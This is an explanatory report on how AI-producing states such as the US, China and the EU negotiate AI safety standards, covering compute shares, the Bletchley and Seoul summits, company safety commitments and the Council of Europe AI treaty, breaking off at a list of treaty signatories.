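# How Major AI-Producing States Behave in International Negotiations over AI Safety Standards

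## The states, the forums and the kinds of commitment

In international negotiations over AI safety standards, governments try to agree on rules, tests or procedures that keep the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) acceptable. These risks include sexual deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the possibility that developers lose control of highly autonomous systems. The resulting texts may be voluntary or legally binding. Such talks multiplied after November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted a summit at Bletchley Park and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration.

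Whether a standard has force depends mostly on a few governments. If every country adopted a rule except the one where the largest developers work, the rule would apply to those developers only when they sold abroad. An "AI-producing state" is any state whose companies or laboratories develop advanced AI models or the chips those models need, and the term includes the European Union. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

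### Who builds advanced AI

Developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a country's stock of these chips roughly indicates what its developers can build. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%.

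Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same shares for March 2025. Measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the totals were about 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and they warn that one additional system could shift the distribution noticeably, but they trust the country shares because they could check them against other data. China's share is less certain. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), using similar data from the research institute Epoch AI, treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds because little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

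Other methods give a similar picture. An October 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs and production records, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about the Chinese figure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which measures capacity by electricity, attributes to the United States 67% of identifiable AI data-centre capacity in 2024 and 73% of the capacity companies have announced for 2030. China has only 2.5 of the 48.5 gigawatts announced. The Federal Reserve economists left China out of their own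 chart of planned sites because they lacked information, so the 2.5 gigawatts is better read as a minimum than as a forecast.

These counts don't show who controls the machines, since a supercomputer in one country may belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. When a US delegation discusses a testing rule, the models and data centres at issue belong almost entirely to private firms, which may not want what the delegation wants.

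Counts of models are less lopsided. The UN panel attributes 59 "notable" models in 2025 to institutions in the United States, 35 to those in China and 13 to those in the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea and one each for the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Stanford HAI used a February 2026 snapshot of a database that Epoch AI curates by hand and keeps extending, which may explain some of the difference between the two counts. "Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats only the United States and China as countries where companies develop frontier models. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with less computing power than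 the paper's threshold.

The other producers have narrower sources of influence. The European Union has little computing power, but it regulates a large market, and the Dutch company ASML supplies at least 80% of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are essential for making leading-edge chips. France has Mistral and plans for a one-gigawatt campus. The United Kingdom has Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) attributes the country's diplomatic strength to its safety research and its open channels to both Washington and Beijing.

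Japan once ranked high in public supercomputing but now plays a marginal part in AI supercomputers, although *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that SoftBank, Fujitsu and NEC operate or have announced private clusters. South Korea has leverage because Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory chips that AI processors depend on. India has at least five of the data centres that matter for advanced AI, according to an Oxford count in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and its start-up Sarvam AI has released models for the country's 22 official languages. Israel contributes partly through networking hardware, since much of Nvidia's data-centre networking equipment descends from Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought in 2020.

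The Gulf states' AI production is still mostly planned. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced sites of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, which would put both ahead of most of Europe. These sites depend on American chips, and Pilz and colleagues point out that Washington could cut off the supply if foreign projects threatened its lead. Taiwan, by contrast, has few models of its own, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, already fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

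### What a state can agree to

Negotiators have concentrated on five subjects. They draft principles, such as a pledge that AI should be safe and respect human rights. They discuss what developers must report about their safety practices, and whether someone should test a model before its release. They also discuss incident notification, in which one government warns others of a serious AI accident or attack, if possible through an incident channel set up beforehand. The fifth subject is limits on use, such as a ban on weapons that select and attack people without human control.

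A state takes on very different burdens depending on the text. Four steps, from lightest to heaviest, make the texts comparable:

1. A statement of principles. The state endorses a set of aims and owes nobody an account of what it does next. The United States did this in 2019 when it endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies.
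2. A duty to report. Governments or companies disclose how they handle risk, in a form that others can compare. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a reporting framework of this kind for developers, though taking part is voluntary and the "duty" is therefore a promise.
3. Outside testing. Someone other than the developer examines the model. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment.
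4. Binding law. The state accepts a legal duty towards other states. The Council of Europe's AI treaty of 2024 places such duties on each state that ratifies it.

Incident notification belongs on the second step. Limits on use can appear on the first step as a declared intention or on the fourth as a prohibition.

One weakness of the scale is that its first three steps describe what a state or its companies must do, while the fourth describes the legal form of the promise. A binding promise does not always require more than a voluntary one. A treaty may commit its parties to aims so general that hardly any conduct would violate them, while a voluntary agreement can let government experts test an unreleased model within a month. Some arrangements also fall between steps. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive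 order of June 2026 under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order allows the access that testing would need but does not mention testing.

The interests of producers and other states diverge most at the third step. The UN panel notes that government experts currently receive mainly the test data that developers choose to share. Outside testing would change that, and the burden would fall on the few companies with frontier models and the governments that host them. A country with no such company can endorse outside testing without taking on any of this burden, so a declaration with dozens of signatures may have few signatories that would bear it.

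### Signing, abstaining and breaking a promise

A promise in a declaration or a code of conduct is a political commitment. It creates no duty in international law, and a government that ignores it risks embarrassment at most. A binding commitment is a duty under a treaty that is in force for the state concerned. A state normally takes on such a duty in two stages. First, a minister or ambassador signs the treaty, which signals that the government accepts the wording and intends to consider joining. The state later consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after its legislature approves. In the United States, the president can sign a treaty alone, but ratification normally requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Until it ratifies, a signatory need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that obligation by announcing that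 it will not ratify.

Abstention means that a state takes part in a vote and supports neither side. How much it matters depends on the voting rule. If 90 of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly vote for a resolution, 10 vote against it and 93 abstain, the resolution passes, because the Assembly counts only the votes for and against. A majority rule like this lets willing states move ahead and records which states were unwilling. Under a consensus rule there is no vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and a single objection stops the decision, so drafters tend to weaken the text until the most reluctant government can accept it.

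Consensus can also hide disagreement. In August 2025 the General Assembly approved by consensus a resolution creating the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI. The United States did not block the resolution, but it had not accepted the idea behind it. The next month, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the US official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

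A carve-out is a clause that exempts an actor or activity from an agreement, most often private companies or national security. The Global Dialogue's mandate, for example, excludes military uses of AI. Carve-outs make agreement easier because a government can join while keeping the activity it cares about most outside the text. The number of states that joined is therefore hard to interpret without checking what the text covers.

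Refusal and defection are different kinds of non-cooperation, though people often confuse them. Refusal means declining to sign an agreement, voting against it or staying away from it. Defection means breaking or abandoning a commitment that the state had already accepted. (Game theorists use "defection" for any choice not to cooperate, which would cover both.) The United States, for example, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. The Paris decision was a refusal, because the declaration was a new text and the United States had promised nothing about it. Showing that the United States defected from Bletchley would require evidence that it stopped doing something it had committed to there, and a declaration of principles contains few commitments specific enough for that.

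A signature alone is therefore poor evidence of a state's behaviour. The text may describe only what the state already does, nobody may be checking compliance, or a new government may take a different view, as happened in Washington between 2024 and 2025. Refusal is not much better. The administration that rejected global governance of AI also turned down the Paris declaration, yet its testing centre signed the evaluation agreements of May 2026, which sit two steps higher on the scale than that declaration. A state's actions before and after signing are more informative, when anyone can find out what they were.

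Leadership means proposing the text, hosting the talks or founding the body through which others commit. It overlaps only partly with accepting constraints. A host has a large say over the agenda, the guest list and the first draft, which it can use to keep out terms it dislikes.

### Where the talks take place

Each forum has its own membership and its own way of reaching a decision.

| Forum | Who sits there | How a text takes effect |
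|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | Governments that the host invites, alongside companies and researchers | Each government decides whether to endorse a non-binding declaration |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Agreement among all members; the texts are political commitments |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; the US, Canada, Japan and Israel were among the outsiders that helped negotiate the AI treaty | The treaty binds the states that ratify it |
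| United Nations | All 193 member states | Majority vote in the General Assembly, though many resolutions pass by consensus; they do not bind |
| Standards bodies | National standards organisations in ISO and IEC, often with company engineers as delegates; governments in the International Telecommunication Union | Members ballot or agree by consensus; use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
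| Weapons talks | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the US, China, Russia, India and Israel | Consensus |
| Direct talks | The US and China | Both governments agree |

China, the second-largest AI producer, is not in the G7, so agreements reached there do not cover it. The UN includes China, the United States and nearly every other state, but Chatham House expects the UN's dialogue to place no binding constraint on either power. A government that dislikes the members or rules of one body can take the issue to another, a practice called forum shopping, or it can found its own. Both powers have founded their own. Tanner and colleagues count 29 states that signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Taiwan, which has no seat at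 the UN, endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement.

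## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, after months of British diplomacy. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had sought President Joe Biden's backing for a summit on a visit to Washington in June, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). China's participation was more contested. The Financial Times reported that the British government had at first described the summit as one for "like-minded countries" and then invited Beijing. *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (Heren, 2023) reported the invitation in September, when the government was also accusing Chinese intelligence of employing a researcher in the British parliament.

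Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him in October to reconsider China's invitation. According to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to abide by a summit agreement. Others in the Conservative Party also criticised the decision, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered that a serious safety strategy has to start by engaging all the leading AI powers, and he repeated this in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said in City AM's *UK minister* that the talks would cover only safety and that Britain would not want to share advances in the technology itself with anybody but its allies.

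The organisers also split the event in two. All the governments took part on the first day and issued the declaration. On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments, which produced a statement on testing models. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended the smaller meeting, according to his ministry, but that Britain did not list him as a participant and he does not appear in the group photograph. China therefore took part without being publicly counted among Britain's allies, which probably made the invitation easier for Sunak to defend at home.

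### What the signatories accepted

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people deliberately misuse them or because the models escape control when their behaviour departs from what humans intend. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems may amplify disinformation.

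The declaration is much less specific about what anyone must do. It does not define catastrophic harm, set a level of capability at which a developer should stop, or require anyone to test a model or report the results. It says developers of frontier systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but the governments only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The governments themselves promised to build risk-based policies that may differ according to national circumstances and law. They said only that they looked forward to the next meeting, in 2024. On the four-step scale, the declaration is a statement of principles.

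The declaration also omits military AI, export controls for chips, and whether developers should release their models openly. Wu had raised the last two in his opening speech, one of them indirectly. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and deceptive content, but its agenda for action covers only frontier risk. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, criticised the summit for neglecting nearer problems such as copyright and election disinformation. They also suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" may bring governments together more easily than disputes over present harms, which could plausibly explain how one text suited both Washington and Beijing.

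Neither the United States nor China gave up much by signing the declaration. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 17 October, and the declaration did not change them. American negotiators could now cite China's endorsement of the idea that developers might lose control of a frontier model, which was useful, but they had no way to make China act on it.

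China gained standing and an audience. Wu shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Wu defended the open release of models and declared that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as an allusion to the chip restrictions. He thought that joining safety talks might at least give China time to work on its own AI. He also described a motive based on relative gains, or what a state gains compared with a rival. If Chinese leaders concluded that the restrictions had put American capabilities out of reach, they might favour strict international rules to slow the United States.

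Real concern may also have played a part. A paper of 26 October calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI had several Chinese academics as co-authors, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Drexel suspected that officials had cleared it beforehand. Later evidence suggests mixed motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the government's backing for a Chinese AI safety association founded in 2025 mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions, although Chinese leaders had also signalled concern about safety.

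Experts disagreed about how far such cooperation could go. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that the two powers could cooperate on a shared interest without better overall relations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Drexel replied that American diplomats who work on climate and space debris complain that China subordinates shared problems to its wider contest with the United States. The Bletchley summit could not settle the disagreement, because neither government had to make a significant sacrifice there.

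### Two more bids in the same fortnight

In the two weeks before the summit, the United States and Britain had also presented their own AI plans. Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that, in Bloomberg's summary, empowered the federal government to set security standards and privacy protections for new AI tools. Sunak had just promised the "world's first" AI safety institute, a government body to test new models, and Raimondo told the summit that the United States would create one too. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American AI policy away from the conference so that it would get more press attention. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit", and Raimondo said that "we will compete as nations".

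Officials on both sides denied any tension. According to a British official, the United States had told Britain about its institute months earlier, and the two governments had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. Officials would probably deny tension even if it existed, but the two countries also concluded bilateral agreements on safety standards around the time of the summit, as Hall and Ray reported. The United States seems to have wanted to keep its lead over Britain without damaging the summit.

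President Xi Jinping announced China's plan, the Global AI Governance Initiative, to a different audience on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China then forwarded it to the UN Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

Parts of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, would have fitted easily into the Bletchley text, including its calls for testing based on risk levels and for AI that always remains under human control. Other parts concern who may build AI and who should make the rules. The initiative calls for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development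 and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase almost certainly refers to the American chip controls. The initiative also favours open-source release, decisions by consensus, more say for developing countries, and UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which signatories agreed to work through existing forums, although the text has none of the clauses on exclusive groups or supply chains. China had published its own demands two weeks earlier, so it could accept a British text without appearing to give them up. At the summit, its delegation again urged more representation for developing countries, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

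The idea that both powers were competing to lead is therefore partly right. China's Initiative was a bid for leadership, aimed at the UN and at developing countries. Chinese officials later claimed that many countries had responded well, according to the state-run Global Times. Biden's order was domestic policy and gave other states nothing to join, so the American institute is better evidence of a US bid to lead. On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, Raimondo published a strategy for the institute and announced plans to bring several countries' institutes together in San Francisco, according to the Korea Economic Institute. By then the United States was trying to lead a group of its partners on model testing, while China was seeking a role for the UN in which every state would have a say, so the two bids hardly overlapped.

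### Who signed in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21–22 May 2024. Leaders issued a declaration on the first day, and ministers from a larger group of countries issued a separate statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts and lists their signatories, and China is on neither list.

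| Text | Accepted by | China? | Most specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | To keep cooperating on frontier risks |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | No | Governments and developers to work together on safety testing |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | To support AI safety institutes and cooperation among them |
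| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | To aim for proposals on thresholds of severe risk before the next summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | One company | To stop a model if its risks cannot be kept below the company's thresholds |

The leaders' group at Seoul, which backed the Seoul Declaration, included ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten, with the EU, had formed the inner group at Bletchley and appear in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from that summit's second day.

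Most of the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration also signed the ministers' statement at Seoul. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, so the statement was not confined to close American allies.

Some accounts, including the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, wrongly say that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. The list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* omits China, and a note beneath it explains that China attended in person and joined the safety discussions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation*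 (2024) also lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) likewise reported that China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement.

China's absence from the leaders' declaration doesn't mean the same thing as its absence from the ministerial agreement. No Chinese official attended the leaders' session, and the Asia Pacific Foundation mentions invitations to China only for the ministerial session and a parallel forum, so China may never have had the chance to sign the declaration. China did attend the ministerial session but refused to join the agreement, which is different from breaking a commitment it had already made.

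Beijing published no reason that would settle the matter. In November 2023, its technology ministry had also declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. The texts offer some clues. The Seoul leaders committed to promoting "democratic values" and praised the G7's code of conduct, neither of which China was likely to endorse. The ministers left out both. They mentioned human rights, but the Bletchley Declaration had too, so that wording probably wasn't the obstacle.

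The ministers added a larger role for governments in testing. They recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines through AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The first institutes were British and American, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* lists Japan, South Korea and Canada as the next countries to announce one. China had called for risk-based testing in its own Initiative, so it is unlikely to have objected to testing itself. It may have objected to rules written mainly by American partners, which would explain why it accepted principles at Bletchley but neither the testing statement nor the Seoul ministerial text. However, Chinese leaders may have preferred the UN or seen little benefit in a second signature, and two cases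 are too few to show which explanation is right.

### The companies' promises

The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. On the first day, 16 of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The hosts announced the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

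Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, such as misuse by criminals. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and describe how the company would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and publish them before the Paris summit of February 2025.

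Suppose a company decides that its models must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, then finds in testing that a new model does. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, restrict access to it, and test again. If the help is still available after every safeguard, the company has promised to stop. The commitments leave the most important judgements to the company, including what counts as substantial help and whether the safeguards work, and give no outside body the authority to overrule it.

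The Chinese firm Zhipu signed the commitments, while the Chinese government stayed outside the ministerial statement. One firm's signature is little evidence of the rest of the industry's position. The original 16 signatories did not include Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu, which made what Henshall called China's equivalent of ChatGPT. The British government had added further organisations to the list by February 2025. Chinese developers also had a domestic alternative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported in 2025 that 17 of them had endorsed a separate set of safety commitments.

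Companies already had a poor record of keeping such promises when they signed the Seoul commitments. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico found in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work whose figures need caution, counts 12 of the 16 Seoul signatories as having published frameworks by December 2024, two months before the deadline, and describes the frameworks' quality as very uneven. Publication is the easiest promise to check, but a company can publish on time and still set its thresholds so high that no model it expects to build would trigger its promise to stop.

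The governments' wording was far weaker. Ministers "recognised" that they had a role in managing risk and stated an "ambition" to develop proposals on thresholds with companies and researchers before the Paris summit. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said openly that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to define when risks become severe.

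This division of labour was practical because companies know their models best and can change their procedures without waiting for a legislature. Sunak was also reluctant to regulate early because he thought governments first had to learn what the models could do. More than half of the signatories were based in the United States, and the arrangement brought the largest American developers under a common set of promises without placing any new duty on the US government. It also let a Chinese company take part without committing the Chinese state, though there is no evidence that Beijing arranged this.

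The drawback is that no government is accountable for a broken promise. If a company withholds a model from testers or quietly raises a threshold, its home state has not broken any agreement. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report that the summits relied on, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

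## The Council of Europe treaty and its treatment of private companies

On 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, Council of Europe ministers in Strasbourg adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Its negotiators argued until the last round of talks over whether governments should accept legal duties concerning private companies.

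### Who negotiated

The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019 and set up a negotiating committee in 2022. Only its 46 members could vote. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the Council's ministers also admitted the EU and "interested non-European States sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe". Eleven states joined the negotiations on this basis: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

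That admission rule made it hard for China to take part in the negotiations. It isn't clear that China wanted to, and it was unlikely to support a treaty based on democracy and the rule of law. China could still join later, but the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) allows non-member states that took no part in the drafting to join only once the treaty is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them. India and Russia also took no part. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

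*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the talks from documents and seven interviews, including one with a government negotiator and one with a European Commission official. Its claims about motives therefore rest on a handful of people. According to the paper, the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission negotiated for all 27 EU states. The United States had no vote, but it had influence because its signature was valuable.

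The European Commission deliberately held up the treaty talks until member states gave it a mandate in November 2022, while the EU was still writing its own AI Act. Serious bargaining began in the spring of 2023. By then governments had shut campaign groups and companies out of the group that drafted the text, although 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry could attend the plenary sessions. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, citing the news site Euractiv, attributes the proposal to exclude them to the United States. Hoxtell adds that Britain and some EU states also wanted confidentiality. Officials told him that leaks had been complicating the talks.

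### The dispute over companies

From the beginning, US negotiators said they could accept binding rules only on governments' own use of AI. They made one exception, for companies working on a public agency's behalf. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them, and so did Israel according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. (CADE describes all five as observers, but Britain is a full member with a vote.)

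The Americans' main reason was domestic. Their delegation offered roughly what the president could deliver without new legislation. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The exception for contractors fits this explanation well, because Congress had already given the executive branch authority over how contractors use AI.

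Industry was pressing for the same outcome, so it is hard to say how much the legal limits mattered on their own. According to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, three technology trade groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken opposing binding duties for companies. They argued that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could undermine American leadership in AI. Individual companies were less vocal in Strasbourg. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but company attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, by which time it was clear that the treaty would place no new direct duties on them.

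The Commission wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and companies alike. Its officials argued that AI can violate people's rights whoever operates it, and they also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act. By January 2024 the two sides were arguing over two models:

- Under an opt-in, the treaty would leave companies out unless a state chose to include them. The United States wanted this.
- Under an opt-out, the treaty would cover companies unless a state chose to exempt them. The Commission offered this as a concession.

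A government determined to exempt its companies could do so under either an opt-in or an opt-out model. But the opt-out would have required it to publicly exempt them from a human rights treaty, which any administration would have found uncomfortable. The opt-out would also have covered companies by default, and many governments with no strong view would probably have left that default in place.

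The talks then stalled. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, by the American law firm Akin Gump, reported that the United States and its allies were threatening not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported that a plenary had ended without a decision on the opt-out and that the text was getting closer to a mere declaration. Negotiators settled the matter in the final round in March 2024.

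### The clause they agreed on

Article 3 requires each party to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying "the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures". A party may change its declaration at any time.

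Hoxtell calls this a victory for the opt-in, and the United States did get what it needed most, since no state has to apply the treaty's detailed duties to its companies. But the clause is stronger than a pure opt-in, because a state that chooses "other appropriate measures" is still legally required to address the risks companies create and must explain publicly how it will do so. The Commission had insisted on the public explanation.

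The second option can require little of a party. According to the explanatory report, it doesn't necessarily require new legislation, and a party may use administrative or voluntary measures. The drafters expect the approaches of parties that choose this option to develop over time. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a future court or meeting of the parties could interpret "appropriate" more strictly.

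### Security, defence and research

The treaty also has three exemptions that apply whichever option a state chooses. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover defence, which the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes from all of the organisation's work. The research exemption covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

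The United States and the EU swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it. They reasoned that a government with a poor human rights record, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on its security services, and that democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds either. EU member states had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the Americans gave way. Each side therefore protected the area where its negotiators lacked authority, which was private companies for the United States and national security for the Commission. Domestic legal limits explain this pattern better than a general American dislike of binding rules does.

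The national security exemption has limits. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers "dual-use" systems, which have both security and civilian uses, when they are intended for civilian use.

### A worked example

Suppose a private laboratory releases a general-purpose model in a state that has ratified the treaty. The laboratory's tests show that the model can produce convincing fake recordings of election candidates, and that it ranks women lower when employers use it to sort job applicants. The treaty covers both risks, since the first concerns democratic processes and the second equality. The treaty's duties fall on the state, which must then decide what to ask of the laboratory.

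If the state has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, it needs measures to ensure that someone identifies and documents these risks and keeps monitoring them after release. The measures must require testing before first use "where appropriate", though the treaty doesn't require an outside tester. If the system significantly affects a rejected job applicant's human rights, the applicant must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. The state must also consider whether any use of the model calls for a ban or moratorium, but it may conclude that none does.

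If the state has chosen "other appropriate measures", it must still address both risks. It could cite an existing law against discrimination in hiring and an industry pledge to label synthetic recordings. If the laboratory broke the pledge, it might face no penalty, and the state could still argue that it had complied with the treaty.

Under either option, the state must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance. Within two years, it must also report on its measures to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of states that have ratified the treaty. The Conference can make recommendations, but the treaty leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means and creates no court of its own.

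The state's duties also depend on what the laboratory does with the model:

| What the laboratory does | State that applies the chapters to companies | State that uses other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model in-house for research | Exempt, unless testing could interfere with rights | Exempt, unless testing could interfere with rights |
| Releases it to the public | Detailed duties on risk management, information and complaints | A general duty to address the risks, possibly through voluntary measures |
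| Runs it for a welfare agency | Detailed duties | Detailed duties |
| Runs it for an intelligence service to protect national security | No duty to apply the treaty | No duty to apply the treaty |

The treaty is less well suited to some of the risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, though a government could reasonably apply its risk management rules to a model that helps someone build such a weapon, since that model threatens the right to life. The research exemption also covers most of the period in which a developer might first discover a dangerous capability. The treaty's legal form places it on the highest of the four steps, but for companies under the second option, its most definite requirements are a declaration and a periodic report, which resemble the second step.

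### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty was still not in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification:

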